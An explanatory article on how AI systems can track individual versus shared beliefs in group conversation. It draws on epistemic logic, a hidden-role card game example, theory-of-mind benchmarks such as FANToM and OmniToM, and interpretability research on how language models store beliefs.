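# Belief tracking in multi-party AI dialogue: how machines can separate individual from shared beliefs

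## What counts as an individual belief and what as a shared one

Belief tracking in multi-party dialogue is the task of recording, while several people talk, what each of them takes to be true and what they take to be true as a group. It has roots in logic and in philosophers' and linguists' studies of conversation. The interest in artificial intelligence is practical, because an assistant in a meeting, group chat or game addresses several people who do not all know the same things. A sentence that reminds one listener of something can reveal a secret to another.

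An *individual belief* is what one participant takes to be true, whether or not anyone else knows about it. *Shared belief* is a general term for what a group believes together: recently mentioned facts, the rules of the group's activity, and norms, which are patterns of conduct that members expect of one another and often never state. The term covers several distinct conditions, which a small card game can illustrate.

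### Five players, two of them spies

In Don Eskridge's game The Resistance, a hidden minority tries to sabotage the majority. Under *The Resistance rulebook*, a five-player game has three loyal players and two spies. Suppose the players are Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve, and Ben and Eve are the spies. Each player secretly looks at a card that assigns their role. Then everyone closes their eyes, and only the spies open theirs, identify each other and close them again. Ben and Eve now know everyone's role, because each has seen the other and there are only two spies. Each loyal player knows only their own role.

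The game then proceeds through a series of missions. For each one, a leader proposes a team, with two players on the first mission and three on the second. All five players vote on the team, revealing their votes at the same time. If a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a success or failure card. The leader shuffles these cards before turning them over, and a single failure card makes the mission fail. Loyal players must play success, while spies may play either card. The loyal side wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones. Players may say anything at any time, true or false, but nobody may show a role card.

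Suppose the first team is Ana and Ben, and one failure card turns up. Ana believes that she is loyal, based on a card that nobody else has seen. Ben and Eve both know who the spies are, and each knows that the other knows. The failed mission is a public event because all five players saw the failure card and saw one another see it. The players also share the rule that loyal players cannot play a failure card, but they took it for granted before the game began. A system that put all of this into one list of facts would be accurate but of little use in talking to these people, because the list would not show who knows what.

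### Mutual, common and distributed belief

Logicians write p for any statement, i and j for participants, and G for a group. With these letters, a few concepts can describe the participants' individual and shared beliefs.

| Notion | Symbol | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual belief | B_i p | i takes p to be true |
| Nested belief | B_i B_j p | i believes that j believes p |
| Mutual belief | E_G p | every member of G believes p |
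| Common belief | C_G p | every member of G believes p, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on without end |
| Distributed belief | D_G p | p follows from the beliefs of G's members taken together |

*Logics of Common Ground* (Miller, Pfau and colleagues, 2017) defines common belief in steps. E_G^1 p is E_G p, which means that everyone in group G believes p. E_G^2 p means that everyone in G believes that everyone in G believes p, and in general E_G^(k+1) p is E_G applied to E_G^k p. Common belief, C_G p, holds when E_G^k p holds for every k ≥ 1. The vocabulary varies a good deal between authors. Miller and colleagues call E_G p "shared belief", and Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, uses both "common belief" and "mutual belief" for C_G p.

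Ana's loyalty illustrates the differences between the first few rows. Ana believes that she is loyal, but Cara and Dan cannot tell, so the group as a whole does not believe it. Among Ana, Ben and Eve, the belief is mutual because all three hold it. Ben and Eve, the two spies, infer it by elimination. The belief is still not common among the three, because Ana does not know that Eve is a spy. As far as Ana knows, Eve may be as unsure of Ana's card as Cara is.

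The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an everyday example of this gap. Every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows it. Once one of them mentions it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The students already knew about the instructor, so the remark adds only to what they know about each other.

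Common knowledge requires a surprising degree of publicity. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, describes a father who tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead. If he tells each child privately, every child knows it, but the group does not have common knowledge of it. If each child has also secretly planted a microphone on all the others, every child knows that the rest have heard the message. The group still lacks common knowledge, because no child knows about the other children's microphones. An open announcement creates common knowledge at once. Turning a mission card face up in front of five people does the same, as does the moment when the two spies, Ben and Eve, look at each other. The rulebook lists a variant, "Blind Spies", that omits this moment. Ben and Eve would then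 each know only their own card and would have no common belief about who the spies are.

At the other extreme, a group can have a distributed belief that none of its members holds individually. Before anyone speaks, Ana, Cara and Dan each believe that they themselves are loyal. Combined with the rule that there are exactly two spies, these three beliefs imply that Ben and Eve are the spies. The three loyal players therefore have a distributed belief about who the spies are, but they cannot work it out by telling each other they are loyal, because a spy can make the same claim and no one may show a card.

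In the usual formal treatment, which *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* follows, each person's beliefs leave certain possible worlds open, and pooling a group's beliefs means keeping only the worlds that every member leaves open. A belief is mutual if every member holds it individually. Under this treatment, every common belief is also mutual, and any belief held by even one member is a distributed belief of the group. But a mutual belief need not be common, and a distributed belief may be one that no member holds.

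Pooling works less well for belief than for knowledge, because beliefs can be false. If Cara becomes convinced that Ana is a spy, no possible world fits both Cara's beliefs and Ana's, so by the definition in the table every statement follows from the pool. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025), in *Graded Distributed Belief*, accept such contradictions and measure them. In their example, one member of a funding committee thinks a project is innovative and another thinks its team is strong; together those two can infer that it deserves money. Two colleagues believe the opposite on each point. Pooling all four members' beliefs produces a contradiction, which the logic grades by how firmly the members hold the beliefs that would have to be dropped to make the pool consistent. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) instead pools what the members have observed, which guarantees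 a consistent result. The second approach is appealing for a game full of liars, but it discards the disagreement, which may well be useful to a tracker.

Much of the older literature models knowledge, whereas a belief tracker needs to model belief. The formal difference is small, because the same system describes belief once the axiom that whatever someone knows is true is removed. David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in his 1969 book *Convention* but later regretted it, because nothing guarantees that what people hold in this way is true.

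### Accepting something for the sake of the conversation

People in a conversation also rely on things they do not believe. These can be part of the *common ground*, which Rubio-Fernandez and Harris (2026), in *Common ground*, define as the information that participants treat as background for the purposes of their interaction. Several people can have the same information without it being common ground. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message. The two men now have the same information without realising it. If she had written to both of them in one email, her visit would have been common ground between them. A list of what Fred and Barney both believe about Betty's plans would be the same in either case, so it cannot serve as a record of common ground.

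For simple conversations, Stalnaker equates common ground with common belief, but he drops the equation because of cases like this one. At a party, Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he also knows whom she means and the drink does not matter, so he talks as if it were a martini instead of correcting her. Bob *accepts* the statement, meaning that he treats it as true for the time being and for a reason, without believing it. Alice may be doing the same, if she too knows that it is water and chose the description because she thought the glass had fooled Bob. Each then wrongly thinks the other believes the drink is a martini, but the conversation still goes well.

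In Stalnaker's general definition, p is common ground in a group when all members accept p for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. The levels above acceptance must be real belief, because even a liar needs his listeners to share the background against which they interpret the lie, and pretending that they share it would not help him. Miller and colleagues define common ground more briefly as common belief in a group G that every member of G accepts p, and prove that the two definitions are equivalent.

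Suppose that after the failed mission in the game, Dan proposes leaving Ana and Ben out of the next team and sending Cara, Eve and himself, on the assumption that those three are loyal. Everyone goes along. Ben and Eve know that the assumption is false. Ana knows it too, because she played a success card, which means that Ben is one spy and the other must be among the three. Cara and Dan are unsure about the players other than themselves. None of the five believes that Cara, Dan and Eve are all loyal, yet they treat it as common ground for the purpose of picking a team.

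Philosophers disagree about whether a common belief can fail to be common ground. In later work, Stalnaker allows for this when someone in the conversation will not acknowledge what everyone believes. For example, when a driver asks a policeman whether they could "settle this right now", both know the driver is offering a bribe, but neither has to admit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common ground calls this position self-contradictory, because Stalnaker also counts belief as a kind of acceptance, so anything commonly believed would also be commonly accepted.

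The game suggests that Stalnaker's examples are right and that the problem is tying acceptance to belief. After the failed mission, Ana knows that Ben is a spy. Ben knows that she is loyal and that she has worked this out, Ana knows that he knows, and so on, because both saw the card and know the rules. It is therefore common belief between them that Ben is a spy, although neither has mentioned it. Ben will still keep telling Ana that he is innocent, and a system that treated his guilt as an agreed premise would misread their conversation. Miller and colleagues' logic allows for this case because none of its axioms implies that someone who believes something also accepts it. This is a good reason for a tracker to store what people believe separately from what they accept.

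### Norms, relationships and rules

The shared beliefs discussed so far have mostly been facts about who is a spy. *Towards Social AI* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning research on social interaction, considers a wider range. It connects individual beliefs with a person's personality and dispositions, and it lists social norms, cultural context, social relationships and game rules among shared beliefs. Its example is a hidden-role game much like the spy game, in which a player concludes over several rounds of talk that two others are allies and that an evasive fourth player is an enemy.

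The survey sorts beliefs by what they are about, whereas the logical definitions sort them by who holds them and who knows that they do. A tracker needs both, because the beliefs on the survey's list are not all shared in the same way. The rulebook says that one failure card makes a mission fail, so any player can treat this rule as common belief and use it as a premise when working out who the spies might be. A norm is not in the rulebook. The rules allow a leader to leave herself off the team, but a particular circle of friends might expect leaders always to include themselves, and might raise their eyebrows at an exception. Such a reaction is a *sanction*, and a newcomer may have little else from which to learn the norm. Relationships are even harder to classify. Only Ben and Eve share the belief that they are partners, so "shared" has no definite meaning unless the group is specified.

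People also misjudge what is shared. In *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices*, Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2018) discuss routines such as commuting. Alice associates driving with efficiency and Bob associates it with fun, so they share the practice only in part, but people form expectations of one another as if they shared it in full. People can also underestimate how widely a belief is shared. Cara may think that leaders ought to include themselves and suppose that only she thinks so. Dan may think the custom is pointless but follow it because he assumes everyone else believes in it. If everyone in the group does the same as Dan, they keep up a norm that none of them holds.

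In symbols, Cara's case is B_i p without B_i E_G p. Dan, by contrast, rejects p. If he believed that every member of the group believes p, himself included, he would believe that he believes p, and on the usual assumptions about belief he would then believe p. He can reject p and still believe that everyone else believes it, or that everyone including himself accepts it. So a program that stores "Dan thinks the group believes p" has to leave Dan out of the group, or it will end up attributing p to him as a belief.

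Data for testing programs on any of this were scarce when Lee and colleagues wrote in 2024. They noted that Werewolf Among Us, a collection of videos of people playing another hidden-role game, had labels for persuasion tactics and votes but no detailed labels for what each player believed.

### What a complete tracker would have to store

For the table of five, a complete tracker needs 5 individual records, one for each player, and 20 records of what one player believes about another's beliefs, since each player has four others to think about. It also needs a record for each of the 26 groups that could hold a common belief (10 pairs, 10 trios, 5 foursomes and the full table). Lorini and Rozplokhas allow any non-empty set of agents to be a group, which for five people gives 31 because it includes the five single players. Mutual and distributed belief need no extra records, because a program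 can work them out from the individual ones.

With n participants, there are n individuals who hold beliefs, n(n − 1) ordered pairs in which one person has beliefs about the other's beliefs, and 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more who might share a belief. In The Resistance, which takes up to ten players, these counts reach 10, 90 and 1,013. Going one level deeper, to what Ana believes that Ben believes about Cara's beliefs or Ana's own, adds 80 records even with five players.

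Miller and colleagues state a theorem that whatever is common belief in a group is common belief in each of its subgroups, so the rules of a game need only one entry, under the group of all players. They also point out that a program need not write out the endless levels of common belief. When it has seen everyone in group G witness the same event, it can store the single sentence C_G p, meaning that p is common belief in G, and use it to answer any nested question about who believes that others believe p.

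The saving has limits. Even before the first mission, each of the ten pairs has its own common belief about whether the two of them are the spies. Ana and Cara both know that they are not, and each knows that the other knows it, while Dan cannot rule out that they are. A program also cannot assemble a larger group's record from those of smaller groups. After the failed mission, "Ben is a spy" is common belief between Ana and Ben, and also between Ben and Eve. Among all three, it is only mutual belief, because Ana does not know that Eve knows.

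Miller and colleagues argue that the theorem is also less reliable for common ground than for common belief. It may be common ground among Australians that English is the language to speak, while a group of immigrants prefers another language among themselves. What a subgroup accepts can depend on who else is present, and in such cases copying the larger group's entry to the subgroup gives the wrong result.

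Tracking individual and shared beliefs differs from *dialogue state tracking*, the established technique with the most similar name. A dialogue state tracker serves a system with one user and a specific task, such as booking a restaurant. It keeps something like a form, with fields for cuisine, area and price, and fills it in as the user talks. If the user first asks for Thai food and then changes to Italian, the new value replaces the old one. Lee and colleagues cite a "neural belief tracker" of this type, in which "belief" means the program's estimate of the user's goals. Because there is only one user, such a tracker does not need to record who else has the information.

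In the five-player game, one player's statement should not overwrite another's. When Ana says that Ben is a spy and Ben answers that Ana is, Ana's record still shows that she believes her accusation. Ben's record shows that he knows Ana is loyal, despite what he said. Cara and Dan may change their beliefs a little in either direction, or not at all. But all five players now commonly believe that Ana and Ben have accused each other, whatever each of them makes of the accusations. This is because an utterance is what Stalnaker calls a manifest event, like a power cut that plunges two people in the same room into darkness. When it happens, everyone present recognises that it has happened and that the others recognise it too.

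## Tracking who has access to each piece of information

An utterance is evident only to the people who are there to hear it. Before a tracker can work out what anyone believes, it needs a record of *information access*, meaning who was in a position to hear, read or see each piece of information. Keeping this record is easy for a person following a chat, but it has been surprisingly hard for language models, largely because a model that has read the whole conversation tends to answer as though everyone in it had read it all too.

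### Recording who received what

A tracker can go through the same steps for every message:

1. Identify who is speaking, whom they are addressing and who else is present.
2. Note what the message conveys, when it arrived and who received it.
3. When someone leaves, take them off the list of people present. They keep what they have already received but get nothing new.
4. When someone joins or returns, put them on the list from that moment. They do not get the earlier messages automatically.
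5. When someone reads back through messages they missed, or hears the news from another person, add them to those who have that piece of information, with the new time and source.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are arranging a games evening in a group chat. They had planned it for Friday, and Dan, who is not yet in the chat, knows about that plan. Cara puts her phone away after the third message. Dan joins just before the fourth, and the app does not show new members earlier messages.

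| Message | Content | Addressee | Who has it at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana announces that the evening has moved to Saturday | Everyone | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| 2 | Ben asks Cara to bring the cards | Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| 3 | Cara agrees | Ben | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| 4 | Ana gives the starting time, seven o'clock | Everyone | Ana, Ben, Dan |
| 5 | Dan replies that he will come straight from work on Friday | Ana | Ana, Ben, Dan |
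| 6 | Ben tells Dan that the evening is now on Saturday | Dan | Ana, Ben, Dan |

After the sixth message, only Ana and Ben have all the information. Dan knows the day and the time, but not that Cara is bringing the cards. Cara knows the day and that she is bringing the cards, but not the time. This *epistemic asymmetry*, in which participants hold different information, arose even though no one kept a secret.

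Dan never received message 1, but he now has its content because Ben repeated it in message 6. The tracker therefore has to link messages to the facts they convey, or it will keep recording that Dan expects to play on Friday. It also has to record when each person received each fact. Message 5 makes sense only if Dan did not yet have the new date when he wrote it, and a tracker that stores only the latest state cannot show that.

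If Cara reads back later that evening, step 5 gives her messages 4 to 6. But her reading is not a manifest event, and unless the app displays read receipts, Ana cannot tell that Cara knows the starting time. The starting time may then be a mutual belief of all four but not a common belief.

### Addressees, side participants and overhearers

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in his 1979 essay "Footing", objected to the habit of describing conversation as if it had one speaker and one hearer. He distinguished the people who officially belong to a conversation from bystanders who happen to hear it, and the person addressed from the other participants. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson developed the idea in "Hearers and Speech Acts" (1982). In their terms, when Ben asks Cara to bring the cards, Cara is the *addressee* and Ana is a *side participant*, who belongs to the conversation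 but does not have to respond. If Ben's flatmate reads the message over his shoulder, the flatmate is an *overhearer*.

Clark and Carlson argued that a speaker in such a group does two things at once. Ben makes a request of Cara and also informs all the participants that he is making it. This is why Ana can stop worrying about the cards, although nobody spoke to her. A tracker should credit a side participant with the same information as the addressee and record the exchange as common belief among all the participants. It should add the same information to the flatmate's individual record only, because Ana and Cara don't know that anyone else was reading. An assistant in a group chat is a side participant most of the time, so it should store what it reads and usually keep quiet.

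Receiving a statement is also different from believing it. In the spy game, Ana hears Ben's claims of innocence but knows they are false. A listener can also mishear, forget or doubt a statement, and one listener believing it doesn't mean the group accepts it. People can also believe things they haven't been told. Dan might guess that someone is bringing cards to a card game. So access is evidence about belief, and it is strong evidence when the speaker is trustworthy and the listener has no reason for doubt.

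*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Jung and colleagues asked models what characters perceive and what they believe as a result. The models could identify what a character had perceived but still struggled to infer the resulting belief.

### FANToM

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of access tracking that researchers still use. InstructGPT, a language model, wrote the test's 256 small-talk conversations, in which characters come and go and up to five take part at a time. In one, Kailey steps out for coffee, the others talk about Linda's golden retriever, and Kailey returns without having heard the breed. The model under test reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and then answers three kinds of question, each in two forms.

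| Kind of question | Example | Forms of answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free text; a choice of two answers |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | A list of names; yes or no for each person |
| Information access | Given that Linda has a golden retriever, who knows this? | A list of names; yes or no for each person |

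All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda's dog came up, so anyone who kept track of that should be able to answer them in any form. A set of questions counts toward the strict "All" score only if every answer, excluding the free-text one, is right. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 12.3 and humans scored 87.5.

GPT-4 did much better on some of the questions taken separately. It chose the right belief 73.3% of the time, but it produced a fully correct list of names for only 37.8% of the answerability questions and 36.4% of the access questions. Kim and colleagues call this inconsistent success "illusory" theory of mind. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its "All" score to 26.6. Giving it the full conversation instead of the relevant part, without step-by-step reasoning, lowered the score to 4.5. Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, on some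 of the conversations and tested it on new topics. It chose the right belief 93.4% of the time, about as often as humans, but its "All" score was 53.7.

The human score of 87.5 percent is imprecise because it comes from only 11 student volunteers, who together answered 32 sets and got 28 right. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from the low 70s to the mid-90s. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues thought redundant for people, while the models had to get those right as well.

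A 2026 rerun tested newer models on 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. A language model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the answers, whereas Kim and colleagues had used word matching and text similarity. Fairer grading may explain some of the rise from 12 to 67, but probably not most of it. The newer models did well at choosing between two beliefs but, like the older ones, were worse at listing everyone who knew something.

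The models made two kinds of error. Sometimes a model assumed that a latecomer knew what had been said before they arrived. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel then joins with a story of his own. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard Josue's story. In other cases, a model credited people with a belief only if there was explicit proof, which led it to leave people out of its lists. Cash was present when Jada praised Tatianna for turning a challenge into an opportunity, but GPT-5.5 was too cautious in inferring what Cash had taken from this.

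A similar trade-off appeared in 2023 on the FANToM benchmark, where step-by-step reasoning made most models less likely to include people who had missed the information but more likely to exclude people who had heard it. Some of this caution is defensible, since people don't always believe what they hear. But FANToM's characters are making small talk and have little reason to doubt each other, so the benchmark can treat hearing something as nearly the same as believing it.

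At least one item in the rerun may have a wrong answer key. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and then Elena leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is what Collin believes about Nina's knowledge of the tradition. According to the key, he believes she does not know it, because she was absent when he explained it. The model answered that he believes she does know it, because he has apparently mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer fits the conversation as written better than the key does.

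The confusion probably comes from how Kim and colleagues generated the conversations. Their instruction for adding a character always described someone who "comes back after leaving", even if that person had not been there before. In a sample they print, Hazel leaves to look after her pet, and Alec, who has not yet spoken, enters with "Hey, I'm back!" Human checkers removed about 8.6% of the question sets as erroneous, but this kind of mistake is easy to miss. The Nina item also shows that the procedure above is incomplete, because a tracker needs to know who is present and, when people can be mistaken about it, whom each participant *thinks* is present.

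### More speakers, and more than one user

In *LLM performance on multi-interlocutor NLI tasks*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden, Snepvangers (2026) found that five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters stayed at around 60% accuracy however many people were talking. He was testing whether accuracy falls as a group grows, as would be expected when there are more records to keep. The models read transcripts of real conversations with two to seven speakers and had to say whether a given statement followed from the conversation, contradicted it or did neither. He kept the excerpts to about the same length so that extra speakers did not also mean more text.

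That is weak evidence about speakers in either direction. A simple classifier given only the statement had already reached 58.9% on the same data. The models may therefore have been using cues in the statements' wording, so adding speakers would hardly lower their accuracy. The statements were also written from the last speaker's point of view, which was not explained in the prompt. When Snepvangers revealed the conversations one utterance at a time, accuracy did not jump when that speaker first appeared. This again suggests that the models were not following individual people. However, these were small models, and the thesis provides little evidence about larger ones.

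Step 1 of the procedure, working out who is talking to whom, gets harder when several users share an assistant. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, October 2026) tests this with two simulated users and an agent in a virtual room. On each turn, the agent has to decide whether to answer or stay silent. When the addressee was clear from the words, Qwen3.6 27B decided correctly 99.5% of the time and Mistral Small 3.2 24B 98.6%. Nemotron 3 33B answered 61.9% of the turns clearly meant for the other user, some of which named that user.

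Other turns would suit either listener, such as a question about the most critical success factors for a project. On these, Qwen3.6 was right 56.0% of the time, little better than chance. Adding a line about which way the speaker was facing raised this to 99.5% when the speaker faced the person they were addressing. On 120 turns where the speaker faced the wrong way, the same line lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy from 55.0% to 9.2% and Mistral Small's from 62.5% to 11.7%. Warning Qwen3.6 that people sometimes look away from the person they are addressing, and telling it to put the conversation first, raised its accuracy only to 18.3%.

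The low scores are less bad than they look because the test used deliberately ambiguous wording. Human annotators who saw only the text of such turns did no better than chance. The speaker's head direction was the only useful clue on those turns, and most people would have followed it too. In a real conversation, more evidence soon arrives, for example when the other user answers the question. An assistant should therefore record the addressee as a guess and revise it if the next few turns suggest the speaker was addressing someone else.

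The same test also checked whether the agent would confuse users when given their profiles. In 1,939 replies about the person speaking, neither Qwen3.6 nor Mistral Small attributed the other user's traits to that person. But when one user asked about the other and the agent had only the questioner's profile, both models answered with facts about the questioner in nearly 30% of cases. Supplying both profiles mostly prevented this error but led the agent to repeat things that the other user had never said aloud.

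### How a language model tracks beliefs internally

None of these models had a separate table of who heard what. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of three of them, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to find out what they do instead. It uses very simple stories, such as one where Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

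A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and builds up a long list of numbers for each token over a series of layers. A component called attention lets later tokens fetch information from earlier ones. Prakash and colleagues found that the models answer the question in four steps:

1. While reading, the model tags Bob, the bottle and beer as the first character, first object and first content. Carla, the cup and coffee get tags for second place.
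2. At the word "beer", the model stores copies of the tags for Bob and the bottle alongside beer's own tag.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, which brings their tags to the end of the text. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "beer" and fetches the tag for "first content".
4. With this tag, the model looks back once more and fetches the word "beer".

They call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one copy on the coat and one in the owner's pocket. The model labels information as it reads and retrieves it when needed, so it does not have to predict which question will come.

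To test this account, Prakash and colleagues swapped parts of the model's internal state between stories. In one example, the correct answer to the original story is coffee, which comes second. The other story reverses the order and uses new drinks, so its correct answer is tea, which comes first. The researchers took the numbers at the last token from the tea story and inserted them at the same place in the original. With numbers from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then they contained the answer itself. With numbers from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story.

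The lookback account predicts the answer "beer", even though beer is the wrong answer to the original question and does not appear in the other story. In the middle layers, the numbers carry only the tag for "first content", and the first content in the original story is beer. This wrong answer is much better evidence than a correct one would be, since it is hard to see how word association could produce it. Each of these experiments used 80 pairs of stories.

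In other stories, a sentence states that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model then creates another tag for this relation and uses it to include information about Carla when answering about Bob. When the researchers replaced the internal state at that sentence with the state from a story in which Bob could see Carla's actions, the answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23. From layer 31 onwards, they had to replace the state at the question instead. In the layers between, they had to make both replacements, as one would expect if each place held half of the ticket. The evidence is consistent with the model fetching Carla's tag, but two characters are too few to confirm this.

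The experiments have limits that matter for group conversation. They used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not how often. The prompts also explained the rules, including that a character forms a belief only by acting or observing. The stories stated who could see whom, whereas in FANToM the model has to infer from a remark about coffee that Kailey will miss the next part of the conversation. With three characters, all three models, which date from 2024, could still solve stories in which nobody could see anybody else, but none could consistently solve stories that specified who saw whom. Stories of this second kind are the closest to a real chat.

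*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that models can retrieve linked items not only by order of mention but also by the name in the question, or by a pointer from the answer to itself. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes where a model stores a value, such as "beer", from the routing that determines whether the model reads it out as a belief or as reality.

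*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026) found no machinery dedicated to beliefs. A false belief mismatches reality in the same way as an out-of-date photograph, and models appear to track both mismatches with the same general method. The researchers identified directions in the model's internal state that correspond to a mismatch in photographs or in the state of a computer program, then pushed the internal state along those directions while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted the answers 75% to 111% as much as using directions taken from beliefs themselves.

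It hardly matters in practice whether a model has a special ability for tracking beliefs, as long as its general ability can keep several people's information separate at the same time. The three-character stories suggest that the models tested already had difficulty doing this.

### Filtering the transcript and writing the record down

An obvious remedy is to do some of the tracking outside the model. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a two-step method called SimToM. The model first picks out the parts of a story that a character knows about, then answers the question from that character's perspective. For Dan, just after he joins the games chat, the first step would leave only the message about seven o'clock. That message doesn't mention Saturday, so the model has no reason to suppose that he has heard about the change. Wilf and colleagues reported a substantial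 improvement over existing methods, with no extra training.

The filter depends on how well the model judges who heard what, which is the ability in doubt. Information can also leak past the filter. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses a version that leaves the complete story in the prompt and instructs the model to rely only on its notes. In a group chat, software that knows when people joined and left could delete the messages sent while a person was absent before the model sees them. That would be safer, although it would still miss anything that people learned outside the chat.

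A more thorough approach is to turn the conversation into a formal record of events and states. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such system, PDDL-MIND, which answered 80.0% of its FANToM questions correctly, or 74.7% without a step that verifies the record. These figures are averages over single questions, so they can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 67.4. The paper gives 87.5 as the human average per question, but in Kim and colleagues' results that is the human "All" score. On individual question types, their volunteers scored between 90.6 and 93.8.

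A model can give a wrong answer even when the record is correct. In an example from *Mind the Perspective* (2026), Victor leaves a conversation, Nyla and Jude carry on, and Victor returns. The system recorded all of this correctly. The model was then asked who Victor believes joined the conversation later. It failed to give the expected answer, Victor himself, because it did not connect "joined later" with the entry for his return.

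Bawatneh and colleagues' OmniToM directly tests whether a model can build a record of who believes what. It consists of 895 short stories with 22,343 statements, most of them about a character's beliefs and the rest plain facts of the story. A model must extract these statements and then label each one in seven ways, including whether it is true, how the character came to believe it and who has access to it. Models have to produce the record rather than use it, so OmniToM does not show how much having one would help. But it catches errors that ordinary questions miss. In one story, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and she moves it to a basket. A model can correctly answer that Bob will look in the box and still wrongly record that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket.

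Models were much better at listing what happened than what each person believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at extraction, scored 78.5 out of 100 for plain facts of the story and 52.9 for characters' beliefs about the world. This score, called F1, combines the share of reference statements a model finds with the share of its own statements that are right. Access was among the hardest labels to assign. The ten models were right between 56% and 75% of the time when labelling information as private, shared by some of the characters, or public. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 50%.

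Mistral Small 24B had the best overall result for access, 74.6%, but this average hides a more serious weakness, as the model recognised only 9.9% of the statements shared by only some characters. It did well on private and public information, which are far more common in the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower overall, at 66.9%, but recognised 78.2% of the partly shared statements. Gemini's result is arguably better for group conversation, because a tracker most needs to be right about information that some people have and others lack.

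The extraction scores need some caution. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference answers, and it scored only 72.9 against human annotators on a small validation set. Replacing GPT-5 as the judge of whether two statements match raised the scores by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

OmniToM's stories are also tidier than real speech. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz had models update a record of each person's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance in six real dialogues. In each dialogue, one person searched a building while another directed them remotely over an audio link. The researchers compared the models' records with those made by people who had also watched the video. For OpenAI's o3-mini, about half of the discrepancies were beliefs or goals that neither the dialogue nor the video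 supported, and about a third were omissions. Some omissions were unavoidable because the searcher never mentioned some of what they saw. Invented entries are more worrying than omissions, because the tracker then lists someone as having information they may never have received.

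## Logical models of private and group belief

Even with a perfect record of who heard what, a tracker still has to work out what everyone believes about everyone else. The number of these beliefs soon grows too large to store each one separately, as in the five-player game. Logicians avoid most of the storage by drawing a single graph of the situations that might be real and marking which ones each person considers possible. A program can then work out individual, nested and common beliefs from the graph when it needs them.

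### Worlds and arrows

A *possible world* is one complete way the relevant facts could be. In the spy game, the relevant fact is who the two spies are. Five players can form ten pairs, so there are ten worlds. Each world's name is the initials of its two spies, so BE is the world in which Ben and Eve are the spies. BE is the actual world.

Each participant has an *accessibility relation*, which is a set of arrows between worlds. If Ana has an arrow from BE to CD, then in world BE she thinks CD might be the real world. A participant believes a statement at a given world if the statement is true in every world their arrows lead to from there. Before the first mission, Ana's arrows from BE lead to the six worlds in which she is loyal, so she believes she is loyal and has no settled belief about Ben. Ben's only arrow from BE leads back to BE, because he has seen who his partner is.

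Nested beliefs need no extra machinery. To find what Ana believes about Ben's beliefs, follow her arrows first, then his from wherever hers end.

For belief, logicians usually require each person to have at least one arrow leaving every world, which rules out contradictory beliefs. Two further conditions make people aware of what they do and don't believe. Unlike knowledge, belief doesn't require an arrow from each world to itself, so all of a person's arrows from the actual world can lead to other worlds, which is how the graph represents false beliefs.

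When the mission with Ana and Ben fails, everyone sees that at least one of them is a spy. This rules out CD, CE and DE and leaves seven worlds. From BE, the players' arrows now lead to the following:

| Player | Worlds the player leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | BC, BD, BE |
| Ben | BE |
| Cara | AB, AD, AE, BD, BE |
| Dan | AB, AC, AE, BC, BE |
| Eve | BE |

Ben is a spy in all three of Ana's worlds, so she believes he is a spy. Cara and Dan each still have a world in which he is loyal.

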